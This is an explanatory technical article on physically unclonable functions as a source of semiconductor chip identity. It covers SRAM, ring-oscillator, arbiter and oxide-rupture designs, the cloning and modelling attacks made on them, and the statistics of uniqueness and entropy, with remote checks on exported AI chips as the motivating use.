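# Physically unclonable functions as a source of semiconductor chip identity

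## Chip identity and the idea of a physically unclonable function

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on uncontrolled variation in manufacturing, so it differs even between chips of the same design. Engineers use PUFs to tell such chips apart, to check that a device is genuine, and to produce cryptographic keys without storing them in memory. Early researchers had smart cards, radio tags and stolen goods in mind. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, still describe the appeal of PUFs in much the same way, as a fingerprint that comes with the silicon and requires no stored secret.

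Chip identity matters for export controls on AI chips. A government that limits where these chips can go may want to check on them remotely, but a remote check is worth little if another device can answer in the chip's place. The owner, who holds the chip and all the equipment around it, may have a reason to arrange such a substitution.

### Identifier, authenticator and key

People use "chip identity" to mean three things. An identifier is a number that names the chip, and anyone can copy it. An authenticator is a proof that this particular chip is answering now. A key is a secret that a device can use to make such proofs.

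A serial number is weak evidence that a buyer still has a chip, because the number can be copied. Suppose a processor has a serial number on its package, and software can read the same number from the chip. A year after the sale, an auditor writes to the buyer and asks for the number. The buyer has resold the processor, which is now in another country, but can still give the correct number from a photograph of the label. Letting the auditor's software read the number directly would not help much, because the buyer controls the machine and can make another device report the same number.

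The auditor needs to ask a question whose answer nobody could have recorded in advance. The auditor sends a random number, the chip combines it with a key that it holds, and the auditor checks the result. Replaying an earlier reply fails because the random number has changed. Copying the label therefore no longer helps the buyer, but copying the key does, because any device with the key can produce the same proofs.

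Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) observed in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* that an embedded identifier can identify a chip but cannot authenticate it. Authentication requires a secret key, which an attacker could try to extract by stripping the chip layer by layer or infer from its power consumption. Strong protection against these attacks, such as the tamper-sensing shell that enclosed the entire processor in a coprocessor sold by IBM, was expensive and difficult. They proposed using irregularities in the silicon to authenticate the chip, instead of a digital key stored in memory.

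### Two transistors drawn alike

A transistor on a chip is a switch whose gate voltage controls the current through the channel beneath. Current starts to flow at the threshold voltage, which depends heavily on dopants, the impurity atoms in the channel. Manufacturers can't control where each atom lands. In *System for providing an integrated circuit with a unique identification*, a patent on a chip identification circuit, Lofstrom explains that two neighbouring transistors from the same mask never quite match because their dimensions result from the random arrival of photons through the mask, and their doping from the random scatter of atoms. Once in place, the atoms stay there unless exposed to unusually strong electric fields or high temperatures. The mismatch is therefore both random and lasting, as a chip identity requires.

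When two transistors receive the same gate voltage, the one with the lower threshold passes slightly more current and charges the next wire sooner, so differences in threshold cause differences in speed. Gassend and colleagues measured such differences on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. They loaded the same configuration onto every FPGA and compared ratios of signal delays. The ratios varied between chips with a standard deviation of 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million, whereas repeated measurements of one delay varied by only 30 parts per million. After allowing for the additional noise from changes in temperature and supply voltage, they estimated that the variation between chips was roughly a hundred times the noise.

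Some variation doesn't help tell chips apart. A flaw in the mask recurs on every chip, and a warm room slows all the transistors on a chip together. PUF designers therefore tend to compare neighbouring parts instead of measuring any one absolutely. Holcomb, Burleson and Fu note in *Initial SRAM State as a Fingerprint and Source of True Random Numbers* that errors in the printed pattern tend to be similar in devices that sit close together, or at the same position in the mask field on different chips. Dopant fluctuations show no such pattern, so the threshold mismatch they cause is better for identifying chips.

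Manufacturers would like to eliminate this variation because it limits how densely they can pack a chip. They have not been able to, and Gassend and colleagues noted that relative variation tends to grow as devices shrink.

### From fingerprints to keys

Lofstrom and two co-authors presented the identification circuit at a conference in 2000. It contains an array of transistor pairs. For each pair in turn, the circuit converts the mismatch between the two currents into a voltage, compares this with the voltage from the previous pair, and outputs one bit showing which is higher. The factory's test equipment records the resulting string, and whoever later finds the chip can look up its string. No chip needs individual programming. *SiidTech Introduces New Silicon Fingerprinting Technology for CMOS ICs* (Shepard, 2000) reported a commercial version that needed about 3,000 transistors for a 128-bit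 identification.

Lofstrom had in mind uses such as tracking items through customs and recovering stolen goods. The circuit supplies an identifier, which may be enough for these uses. The identifier comes from the chip's physical properties, but once it has been read, somebody could program a different chip to return the same number.

The step towards authentication came from optics. In *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*, Armknecht, Maes and colleagues trace PUF research to Ravikanth Pappu, who described "physical one-way functions" in a 2001 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2002 article. Pappu's device was a transparent token full of randomly placed particles that scatter light. A laser beam shone through it produces a speckle pattern, and changing the beam's angle changes the pattern. The token can therefore produce a great many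 outputs, while Lofstrom's circuit produces only one. The input to a PUF was later called a challenge, and the bits it returns were called the response. The token's practical weakness is that the pattern is so sensitive to the laser's angle that the reading device needs very precise mechanics.

Later in 2002, Gassend and colleagues applied challenges and responses to ordinary silicon, using delays instead of speckle. Their paper's title uses the term "physical random functions", but they introduced the abbreviation PUF, for "physical unclonable function", partly because it is easier to pronounce and partly to avoid confusion with the pseudo-random functions used in cryptography.

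Authenticating a chip with a PUF begins with enrolment, the first trusted measurement of the PUF. Before the chip leaves trusted hands, the verifier applies a set of challenges and stores the responses in a secret database. To authenticate the chip later, the verifier sends it one of the stored challenges and compares the reply with the enrolled response. The verifier then deletes that challenge-response pair, because an eavesdropper may have recorded it. The database needs to hold only a tiny part of all possible pairs, but it can run out, and in the basic scheme the chip must then go back to the verifier for a fresh enrolment.

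A verifier cannot require a new response to match the enrolled one exactly, because every measurement contains some noise. It instead calculates their Hamming distance, the number or share of positions in which two bit strings differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2, or 25%. The verifier accepts the new response if its distance from the enrolled one is below a chosen limit.

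In 2007 two groups found that static random-access memory (SRAM), the working memory that most digital chips already contain, can serve as a PUF. Jorge Guajardo and colleagues worked with FPGAs, and Holcomb and colleagues with radio tags. When power arrives, each SRAM cell settles to 0 or 1, and in most cells a slight mismatch between transistors makes this value the same nearly every time. The cell's address serves as the challenge and its power-up value as the response. Holcomb and colleagues divided eight memory chips into 160 blocks of 2,048 bits and compared 800 new readings with the enrolled pattern of every block. Readings differed from the pattern of their own block in fewer than 109 bits, about 5%, and from the patterns of other blocks in at least 685, about a third. Any threshold between those values would have sorted all 128,000 comparisons correctly, though blocks from eight chips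 are an easier test than thousands of separate chips would be.

SRAM has few challenges, however, and one can read the whole memory in a moment. PUFs are therefore divided into two kinds, a distinction that Armknecht and colleagues credit to Guajardo's group. A weak PUF has one or few challenges and is used to derive a key that stays inside the chip. A strong PUF has so many challenges that nobody can record them all, and it is meant for the direct authentication described above. A 64-bit challenge has about 18 billion billion possible values, and reading them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years.

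The names are misleading, because "weak" refers to the number of challenges and not to how hard the circuit is to attack. *A 553F2 2 Transistor Amplifier Based Physically Unclonable Function* (Yang, 2018) describes weak PUFs as a cheaper and more secure replacement for keys in non-volatile memory. It describes strong PUFs as better in theory, but says existing ones are prone to modelling attacks, in which an attacker learns to predict the responses. Armknecht and colleagues also object that cryptographers use "weak" and "strong" for something else (whether an attacker may choose the challenges), and that nobody has offered a practical test of whether a circuit has the enormous number of challenges that the definition of a strong PUF requires.

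### The four claimed properties

Much of the literature attributes four properties to PUFs, under varying names. In terms of Hamming distance they come to this:

- Uniqueness: the responses of two different chips to the same challenge are, with high probability, far apart, ideally differing in half their bits.
- Reproducibility: two responses of one chip to the same challenge are, with high probability, close together, across the whole range of temperature, voltage and age in which the chip has to work.
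- Unpredictability: someone who knows the design and has seen some of a chip's response bits cannot guess the bits still unseen appreciably better than chance.
- Unclonability: nobody, the manufacturer included, can feasibly make a second object or a program whose responses match those of a given PUF about as closely as its own repeated responses match each other.

How well a PUF identifies chips depends on how much responses differ between chips compared with how much they differ between readings of the same chip. A PUF whose repeated readings differ in 20% of their bits can still identify chips if different chips differ in 50%, but a much less noisy one fails if the manufacturing process makes all its chips nearly alike. Uniqueness describes the differences between chips as they leave the production line, assuming nobody has tried to copy one. Unclonability requires that chips remain distinguishable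 even when an opponent with money, equipment and perhaps access to the factory tries to make a copy.

The properties also differ in the kind of evidence that supports them. A laboratory can measure uniqueness and reproducibility on a batch of chips. Unpredictability and unclonability are claims about what no attacker can do, and Armknecht and colleagues concede that, in general, nobody knows whether these claims rest on any provably hard problem. They compare PUFs to ordinary ciphers such as AES, which people trust because years of attack have failed. The comparison is only partly fair, because AES is one fixed algorithm that everyone attacks, while PUFs are a family of circuits, and one design's good record is little evidence that the next is secure.

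### Physical and mathematical cloning

The definition of unclonability mentions an object and a program because there are two ways to copy a PUF. A physical clone is a second chip with the same irregularities. A mathematical clone is a program or table that produces the same responses and need not resemble the original.

The argument that PUFs resist physical cloning is strong. A chip's maker cannot place dopant atoms one by one, so even a forger with the same masks and factory could only produce huge numbers of chips and measure each in the hope of a match. Gassend and colleagues call a PUF "manufacturer resistant" if making two identical ones is technically impossible with feasible resources. Such a PUF reduces the trust that a buyer must place in the factory. However, All About Industries' *A Shared Digital Fingerprint for Enhanced Chip Security Right from Manufacturing* describes a specially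 developed chip that researchers split during manufacture, so that each half carries the same fingerprint and can authenticate the other. This does not let anyone copy an existing chip, but it does let a manufacturer make matching pairs by planning for them from the start, so manufacturer resistance depends on the chip's design and is not a general property of silicon.

Mathematical cloning is the greater worry, and it takes a different form for each kind of PUF. For a weak PUF, the clone is a short table of bits. Holcomb and colleagues considered whether noise might help, since no block of memory ever gave exactly the same 2,048 bits twice. A reader could keep a history and refuse exact repeats. They recognized that this stops only a crude replay, because an adversary who knows the pattern can flip a few bits at random and present a plausible new reading. The adversary still cannot make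 another chip that naturally produces the same pattern. A weak PUF whose response leaves the chip in the open therefore serves only as an identifier, and it can be a source of keys only if the response stays inside the chip.

For a strong PUF the table would be too large, but the attacker may not need one. The number of challenges can double with every bit added to the input, while the number of physical quantities behind the responses grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. Gassend and colleagues recognized that an attacker who determined those quantities could simulate the chip, creating what they called a "virtual counterfeit". They thought this would be very hard because it required errors of no more than 0.01% and because the output depends on the delays in a complicated way. Even so, they considered it the most plausible attack and acknowledged that simple circuits might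 be vulnerable. By the time Armknecht and colleagues wrote, other researchers had shown that a relatively small number of challenges and responses was enough to predict the behavior of many delay-based PUFs with great accuracy.

The most appealing claim in the 2002 paper is that the owner of a smart card with a PUF could lend it to an untrustworthy friend and get it back with no lasting harm, since the friend could not copy the hardware. This holds against physical cloning, but a friend who can query the card for a weekend and fit a model to its answers could imitate the card without copying the hardware.

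In some settings, an attacker does not need a clone of either sort. Gassend and colleagues point out that the basic scheme does not guarantee that a card reader is communicating directly with the original card, because someone in between may be relaying the challenges and responses. The responses are still correct because the genuine chip produces them, even if it is somewhere else.

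## How SRAM, ring-oscillator and arbiter circuits turn manufacturing variation into bits

A PUF needs a circuit that converts a difference of a few millivolts or picoseconds into a definite 0 or 1. SRAM, ring-oscillator and arbiter PUFs all do this by comparing two parts designed to be identical, so any difference between them comes mostly from manufacturing. An SRAM cell compares its two halves as it powers on. A ring-oscillator PUF compares the speeds of two loops, and an arbiter PUF compares the arrival times of two copies of one signal.

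### SRAM: two inverters in a circle

An inverter is a two-transistor circuit whose output is the opposite of its input. An input of 0 turns on the upper transistor, which connects the output to the supply voltage and makes it a 1. An input of 1 turns on the lower transistor, which connects the output to ground and makes it a 0.

An SRAM cell connects two inverters in a loop, so that each one's output is the other's input. If the first inverter's output, Q, is 1, then the second's output, QB, is 0, which keeps Q at 1. The opposite state is also stable, so the cell can store one bit. The inverters use four of the cell's six transistors. The other two connect the cell to the wires used for reading and writing, and they stay off during power-up.

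While the cell has no power, Q and QB are both at 0 volts, which is neither of the stable states. As the supply voltage rises, both inverters have a low input, so both upper transistors begin to conduct and both outputs begin to rise. If the upper transistor feeding Q has a slightly lower threshold voltage than the one feeding QB, it conducts a little sooner and Q rises first. Because Q is also the input of the other inverter, its rise weakens the upper transistor feeding QB and turns on the lower one, which drains QB to ground. With QB low, the upper transistor feeding Q conducts more strongly. The difference grows until Q reaches the full supply voltage and QB is at zero, and the cell holds a 1.

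If the twin has the lower threshold, the same sequence runs the other way and the cell holds a 0. The outcome depends on the net imbalance of the whole cell, including mismatch between the two lower transistors and differences in transistor size.

A perfectly balanced cell would in theory stay halfway between the two states indefinitely. In a real one, electrical noise pushes it to one side or the other. A simple model shows how noise and imbalance combine. Let *m* be the cell's fixed imbalance, positive if it favours a 1, and suppose that noise adds a random amount with standard deviation *s* at each power-up. The cell settles at 1 whenever the sum is positive. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of a 1 is Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

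- A cell with *m* = 0 behaves like a coin toss.
- A cell with *m* = *s* is skewed and gives a 1 about 84% of the time.
- A cell with *m* = 3*s* is stable for most purposes and gives a 1 about 99.9% of the time.

Torrens, Alheyasat and colleagues (2022), in *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram*, powered up a memory of 16,384 cells 1,000 times. About 92% of the cells had a strong tendency to start at one value. The other 8% had no strong tendency, and their probabilities of starting at 1 were spread fairly evenly from about 9% to 91%. Electrical simulation did not reproduce this distribution, so although the model above helps explain the mechanism, the proportion of each kind of cell has to be measured.

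The unstable cells were scattered over the memory with no visible pattern. Other memories of the same design had nearly the same mix of stable and unstable cells, but in different places. Someone who knows the manufacturing process well can therefore estimate how many cells will be unstable, but cannot predict which ones, or which stable cells will start at 1.

Manufacturers make the two halves of an SRAM cell as alike as they can, because a balanced cell is better at keeping its data while a processor reads and writes it. A PUF, however, works better the more unbalanced its cells are. Anyone who uses ordinary memory as a PUF must therefore deal with a minority of unstable cells, either by correcting the errors afterwards or by finding the stable cells in advance and using only those. Torrens and colleagues note that a list of stable cells may need revision as the chip ages. The unstable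 cells can be used to generate random numbers.

### Reading an SRAM PUF on an ordinary chip

An SRAM PUF can give its response only at power-up. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2023) describe the practical difficulty this causes in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*. They used the built-in memory of two ordinary STM32 microcontrollers, small processors made for embedded devices. Resetting such a processor generally restarts the program without cutting power to the memory, which keeps its old contents. The memory can also keep its contents through a brief dip in the supply. In either case, the PUF returns leftover data and authentication fails. The device must therefore cut power to the memory completely, for long enough that the cells lose their charge.

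After a proper power-up, the firmware must read the cells before any other program writes to them. It must then overwrite them so that later programs cannot read the secret from memory. The device can then use the same memory for ordinary data, although Zeinzinger and colleagues recommend setting a separate area aside. The same approach could in principle work on a graphics processor (GPU), if software could read the memory's start-up values before anything overwrote them.

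An SRAM PUF's response consists of its cells' values, so each additional bit requires another cell. Garrard, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory*, classify the SRAM PUF as weak for this reason. They add that a verifier who wants to check responses directly must enrol every cell, because no smaller model can replace the full list of values. This hardly matters for a key that stays inside the chip, because a few thousand cells are enough and the verifier never needs to see their values.

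### Ring oscillators: comparing the speed of two loops

Two inverters connected in a loop settle into a stable state, but an odd number cannot. With three, a 0 entering the first inverter becomes a 1, then a 0, then a 1, so it returns inverted. That 1 then returns as a 0, and every point in the loop keeps alternating between 0 and 1. This circuit is called a ring oscillator.

The signal must go round twice to complete one oscillation. A loop of *N* inverters with an average delay *d* therefore has the frequency

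*f* = 1/(2*Nd*).

A loop of five inverters, each with a delay of 40 picoseconds, oscillates at 2,500 megahertz (MHz), or 2.5 billion times a second. If the inverters on another part of the chip happen to be 1% faster, an identical loop there runs at about 2,525 MHz. Chip makers already use such loops to generate clock signals and to check how fast a batch of chips is.

A counter measures a loop's frequency by counting the rising edges (changes from 0 to 1) at one point in the loop for a fixed time. In 10 microseconds, a loop at 2,503 MHz produces 25,030 edges and one at 2,488 MHz produces 24,880, a gap of 150 counts. In a tenth of a microsecond, the gap would be only one or two counts. Counting for longer separates loops that are closer in speed but slows the reading. Two loops can still tie because counts are whole numbers. Delvaux and Verbauwhede, in *Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO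 PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation*, point out that ties introduce a slight bias, since the circuit must return either a 0 or a 1.

The loops that Gassend and colleagues used in 2002 worked on this principle. Each had one inverter and 32 buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged after a delay. Each oscillation took about 60 nanoseconds, and the counter typically ran for about a fiftieth of a second. Gassend's group then calculated ratios between the loops' frequencies. In 2007, G. Edward Suh and Srinivas Devadas proposed the design now known as the ring-oscillator PUF, which records only which of two loops is faster. It has an array of identical loops, a pair of selectors that connect any two of them, as specified by the challenge, to two counters, and a comparator that turns the two counts into one bit.

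### Why six comparisons do not give six bits

In an example with invented frequencies, ring oscillator A runs at 2,503 MHz, B at 2,488 MHz, C at 2,517 MHz and D at 2,471 MHz. Each comparison of two oscillators produces a bit, which is 1 if the first of the pair is faster.

| Pair | Frequencies (MHz) | Faster loop | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2,503 and 2,488 | A | 1 |
| A and C | 2,503 and 2,517 | C | 0 |
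| A and D | 2,503 and 2,471 | A | 1 |
| B and C | 2,488 and 2,517 | C | 0 |
| B and D | 2,488 and 2,471 | B | 1 |
| C and D | 2,517 and 2,471 | C | 1 |

The response is 101011. Six bits can form 64 patterns, but only 24 of them can occur without a measurement error. Each valid response corresponds to one ranking of the four loops from fastest to slowest, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. No chip can have A faster than B, B faster than C and C faster than A, for instance. On this chip the ranking is C, A, B, D. An attacker who learns that C is faster than A, A is faster than B and B is faster than D can work out the other three bits without measuring anything.

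If the 24 possible rankings of four loops are equally likely, a ranking provides log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. In general, *n* loops allow *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, but these yield at most log₂(*n*!) bits of unpredictable information, where *n*! is the number of possible rankings. In *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (2009), Devadas calculated that 35 loops, which allow 595 comparisons, give 133 bits, and that 128 loops, which allow 8,128, give 716. A designer who treated those 8,128 results as an 8,128-bit secret would overstate its strength more than elevenfold.

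Even log₂(*n*!) is an upper limit, because it assumes that all rankings are equally likely. On real chips, loop speed often changes gradually from one side to the other. If the loops on the left tend to be faster on every chip, an attacker can guess many comparisons from the layout alone. Designers reduce the problem by comparing neighbouring loops, which this gradual change affects almost equally. They can also fit a smooth surface to the measured frequencies and subtract it, leaving the local irregularities.

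The choice of pairs also limits the number of bits. If each loop belongs to only one pair, *n* loops give *n*/2 bits, and no comparison helps an attacker guess another. Comparing each loop with the next one along a chain gives *n* − 1 bits. One bit in the chain can help predict the next, though no bit completely determines another, so Delvaux and Verbauwhede are too generous in calling up to *n* − 1 such bits independent. With three equally matched loops, if A is faster than B, the probability that B is slower than C is two in three, because A, B, C is only one of the three equally likely rankings that put A ahead of B. Devadas recommends the conservative choice of using each loop once, so a 128-bit response takes 256 loops.

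Ranking loops by speed in groups larger than two can produce more bits from the same hardware. Yin, Qu and Zhou developed this approach in *Design and Implementation of a Group-based RO PUF*. Eight loops give four bits when split into four separate pairs, up to 9.2 bits in two groups of four, and up to 15.3 bits in one group of eight. However, all the loops in a group must differ enough in speed for their ranking to survive noise, which is harder to arrange in larger groups.

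The ring-oscillator PUF is a weak PUF. Even 256 loops allow only 32,640 comparisons, and anyone with access to the circuit could record them all or work them out by measuring the 256 frequencies.

### The arbiter: a race between two edges

In an arbiter PUF, the number of possible comparisons grows far faster than the size of the circuit. A rising edge enters the circuit and splits into two copies, which travel along an upper and a lower path through a chain of switch stages. Each stage is controlled by its own bit of the challenge. The edges go straight through a stage if its bit is 0 and swap paths if it is 1.

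The chain ends in a latch, a circuit that stores one bit. This latch is the arbiter that gives the PUF its name. The upper path leads to its data input and the lower path to its clock input. When an edge reaches the clock input, the latch stores the value at the data input, which is 1 if the upper edge has already arrived and 0 if it hasn't.

A chain with only two stages is enough to show how the challenge changes the result. Suppose the stages on one chip have these delays, in picoseconds:

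| Stage | Upper to upper | Lower to lower | Upper to lower | Lower to upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | 99 | 101 |
| 2 | 102 | 101 | 101 | 100 |

With the challenge 00, both edges go straight through. The edge on the upper path arrives after 100 + 102 = 202 picoseconds and the one on the lower path after 103 + 101 = 204, so the response is 1. With 01, the edges cross in the second stage. The one that began on the lower path now reaches the latch's data input after 103 + 100 = 203 picoseconds, while the other reaches the clock input after 100 + 101 = 201, and the response is 0. The remaining challenges work the same way:

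| Challenge | Arrival on upper path | Arrival on lower path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 202 | 204 | 1 |
| 01 | 203 | 201 | 0 |
| 10 | 203 | 200 | 0 |
| 11 | 199 | 202 | 1 |

On another chip the delays would differ by a few picoseconds and so might the responses.

Each extra stage doubles the number of challenges, so a circuit with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴, each selecting a different pair of paths. This is why the arbiter counts as a strong PUF. However, the paths share parts. Each stage has four delays, so 256 delays determine the timing of all 2⁶⁴ pairs. This sharing makes the circuit cheap to make, but it also helps an attacker build a mathematical clone.

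Gassend and colleagues had already built chains of crossing stages, but they fed one of the two edges back to the start and measured how fast the resulting loop oscillated. An arbiter needs no counter and produces its output after a single pass. But that output is only one bit, and if the two edges arrive almost together, the latch may settle either way.

A designer can get a longer response by building several chains side by side or sending several challenges through one chain. In *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, Herder, Yu and colleagues describe a radio-tag chip that used the second method. A shift register (a row of one-bit stores with feedback) expanded one 64-bit challenge into a long sequence of bits. The chip took successive challenges from this sequence and ran the arbiter once for each bit of the response. It then scrambled the output to make the arbiter harder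 to model.

### Feed-forward, XOR and interpose variants

The plain arbiter was so easy to model that Devadas, one of its developers, titled a slide "Arbiter PUF is not a PUF". Most later designs keep the switch chain and add something that makes the relation between challenge and response less regular.

A feed-forward arbiter has an extra latch partway along the chain. The latch records which edge is ahead at that point and controls a switch further on. The position of that switch therefore depends on the chip's own delays instead of being set directly by the challenge, so it can differ between two chips that receive the same challenge. The extra latch takes up little silicon, but an unreliable decision there can change the rest of the race. Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues, in *The Interpose PUF*, regard designs with more than eight such connections as too unreliable to be practical.

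An XOR arbiter sends the same challenge to several complete chains and combines their outputs with exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. If four chains return 1, 0, 1 and 1, the response is 1, and if any one of them had returned the opposite, the response would be 0. An observer sees only the combined bit and cannot tell what each chain returned. Noise that flips one chain's output also flips the response, which limits how many chains a designer can usefully combine. Devadas put the limit at about eight with reasonable noise, which requires 512 stages if each chain has 64.

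The interpose PUF arranges XOR arbiters in two layers. The upper layer of *x* chains receives the original *n*-bit challenge and produces one bit. The circuit inserts that bit at a fixed position in the challenge, making it *n* + 1 bits long, and passes the result to a lower layer of *y* chains. Only the lower layer's output leaves the circuit. As in the feed-forward design, one control bit depends on the chip, but here a separate set of chains produces it. A design with three chains in each layer and a 64-bit challenge needs 3 × 64 + 3 × 65 = 387 stages, almost the same as an XOR arbiter with six chains. Nguyen and colleagues presented the design as secure against all known attacks that learn from responses. *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) refuted this claim by modelling the two layers separately.

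### Oxide rupture: a comparison made only once

SRAM, ring-oscillator and arbiter PUFs repeat their comparison at every reading, so noise can change the result. An oxide-rupture PUF, also known as a tunnelling PUF, makes the comparison once and keeps the result.

The antifuse PUF is based on a kind of permanent memory. An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer of oxide. A high voltage breaks the layer down and leaves a conducting path that remains when the power is off. In ordinary antifuse memory, the manufacturer writes data by choosing which layers to break. In the PUF, the circuit applies the voltage to two oxide layers side by side, and tiny differences in their thickness and quality determine which breaks first. Once one layer conducts, the voltage on the other drops, so it stays intact. A broken left layer can then stand for 0 and a broken right layer for 1.

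The method works because the current tunnelling through an oxide layer changes exponentially with the layer's thickness, so a very small difference in thickness has a large effect on the current. Charles Hsu, who started the work at the Taiwanese company eMemory, describes the original experiment in the foreword to *PUF-based Security Solutions and Applications* (Liu, 2024). At a high enough voltage, only one oxide layer in each pair carried a significant current, and it was equally likely to be the left or the right. Hsu gives no sample size or error rate, and the book's publisher, PUFsecurity, sells the technology.

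After programming, broken and intact layers differ greatly, and reading the bit is much like reading any antifuse memory. The result is a weak PUF that resembles a stored key, except that the key's value came from chance and nobody had to write it into the chip. The chip has no PUF response until it is programmed, whereas an SRAM cell has its imbalance as soon as it leaves the production line.

### Silicon cost and where the circuits are available

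SRAM usually requires the least extra hardware because the chip already contains it. Each cell has six transistors, so 128 raw bits take 768. A ring-oscillator PUF that uses each loop once needs 256 loops for the same number of bits. With five inverters per loop, that is 2,560 transistors before adding the selectors and counters. Making the bits more reliable can multiply the number of loops. One scheme that Devadas describes makes eight comparisons for every bit and keeps the one with the largest difference in frequency, so 128 bits require 2,048 loops if none is reused. In either design, a real key needs more raw bits than its length because the chip must correct errors in the response.

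An arbiter is very small if the application can wait for its bits one at a time. On the radio-tag chip, the 64-stage chain and its shift register together occupied less than 0.02 square millimetres, even in an old manufacturing process with features of 0.18 micrometres. The radio circuits and other standard parts took up most of the chip. XOR and interpose designs take up more area, roughly in proportion to the number of chains, but a few hundred stages are still negligible on a large processor. Herder and colleagues stress that very cheap devices can also do without a separate circuit for cryptography, because a strong PUF can answer a verifier directly. A large processor that already has such a circuit gains much less from this.

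The designs differ more in their need for a dedicated circuit than in area. An SRAM PUF can run on an existing microcontroller with only new firmware, provided the firmware can read the memory before other software uses it. A ring-oscillator PUF needs its own circuit, but it can be built entirely from standard logic. The loops must have identical layouts, but the rest of the circuit can be placed anywhere, so the owner of an ordinary FPGA can add one by loading a configuration. Devadas reports tests on 15 Xilinx FPGAs.

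An arbiter is harder to fit into an FPGA because its two paths must match along their whole length, and the user has only the wires the manufacturer provided. If one path is longer by design, its signal arrives last on every chip, so the response carries little information about any particular chip. Nguyen and colleagues found that their FPGA versions did not differ enough from chip to chip, and proposed a custom chip as the next step. An oxide-rupture PUF needs special oxide pairs and a high-voltage source, so it cannot run on an existing FPGA or microcontroller unless the manufacturer has built it in.

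Garrard and colleagues describe SRAM PUFs as the most commonly available kind. Chip designers can license them as ready-made blocks, and Intrinsic ID was an early specialist in this business. Intrinsic ID's *What is a Physical Unclonable Function?* describes a root key that the chip never stores but rebuilds from the PUF whenever it needs it. The chip can derive other keys from this root key.

PUFsecurity licenses its oxide-rupture PUF as part of a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identifying secret and that all other security checks rely on. Its PUFrt block combines the PUF with permanent antifuse memory, a random number generator and protection against tampering. A larger block, PUFcc, adds circuits for encryption and digital signatures. The company markets both for AI processors and small connected devices. A chip designer who buys either block can use the PUF to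 protect keys that the manufacturer has written into the chip.

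## Uniqueness: whether two chips can be confused

A PUF can identify a chip only if no other chip gives a response close enough to be mistaken for it. Engineers check this with two Hamming distances. The inter-chip distance is the distance between the responses of two different chips to the same challenge. The intra-chip distance is the distance between two responses of one chip to the same challenge. For *m* chips with *n*-bit responses, the average inter-chip distance covers every pair of chips *u* and *v*:

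average = 2/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ HD(*Rᵤ*, *Rᵥ*)/*n*

The ideal intra-chip distance is 0%, though noise, temperature and ageing keep real chips above it. The ideal inter-chip distance is 50%, the average for two strings of fair coin tosses. A higher distance would be no better, because if two chips differed in every bit, anyone who had read one would also know the other. The average for a large group can't be much above 50%, because even when the group splits evenly between 0 and 1 at a bit position, only about half of its pairs differ there.

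### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the largest distance from the enrolled response that a verifier accepts. A false match occurs when a different chip's response falls within the threshold, and a false reject occurs when the genuine chip's response falls outside it. Raising the threshold makes false rejects rarer and false matches more common. In a laboratory batch, one threshold can often avoid both errors, as it did for Holcomb and colleagues' memory chips. A fleet of millions contains far more pairs than any laboratory can measure, so its false-match rate has to be calculated.

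Suppose a response has 256 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the verifier tolerates up to 64 differing bits. Two random chips differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a match requires a result eight standard deviations below the average. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

P(match) = Σ C(256, *k*)/2²⁵⁶ for *k* = 0 to 64, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

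A fleet of five million accelerators has 5,000,000 × 4,999,999/2 pairs, or about 1.25 × 10¹³. The expected number of false matches is therefore about 0.003, which means that roughly one such fleet in 300 would contain a pair that the verifier could confuse. Keeping the threshold at a quarter of the bits but changing the length gives very different results:

| Bits | Threshold | Chance that two random chips match | Expected matching pairs in the fleet |
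|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 80,000 |
| 256 | 64 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 0.003 |
| 512 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻³¹ | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The last column matters most if the verifier has to find a chip in the registry from its response alone. If the chip also reports a serial number, the verifier makes only one comparison, and even with 128 bits the wrong chip passes about six times in a billion. An owner trying to pass off another chip as a missing one gets one try per chip, so with 10,000 spares the chance that any of them passes is only about six in 100,000.

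A stricter threshold also helps, but it increases false rejects. If the verifier tolerates 16 differing bits out of 128 instead of 32, the expected number of matching pairs in the fleet falls from 80,000 to about 0.000004. If each bit independently has a 5% chance of error, a genuine chip will practically never exceed 32 errors, but it will exceed 16 about once in 4,300 readings.

### Bias and min-entropy

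These calculations assume fair and independent bits. If every cell instead has a probability *p* of being 1, two chips differ at a given position with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.6 this is 48%, two percentage points below the ideal of 50%, but with 256 bits and a threshold of 64, the expected number of false matches in the fleet rises from 0.003 to about 0.4.

Bias also makes a response easier to guess. Min-entropy measures this difficulty in bits:

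H = −log₂(*p*ₘₐₓ)

Here *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the most likely value. A fair cell has a min-entropy of 1 bit, and a cell that is 1 with probability 0.6 has −log₂(0.6), or about 0.74 bits. For 256 independent cells of this kind, the total is about 189 bits. The best single guess, a string of 256 ones, succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁸⁹. A 128-bit key would need at least 174 of these cells, and more in practice because the helper data for error correction leaks some entropy. The more familiar Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, would give 0.97 bits per cell. That overstates the security of a key, because an attacker with one attempt will guess the most likely value.

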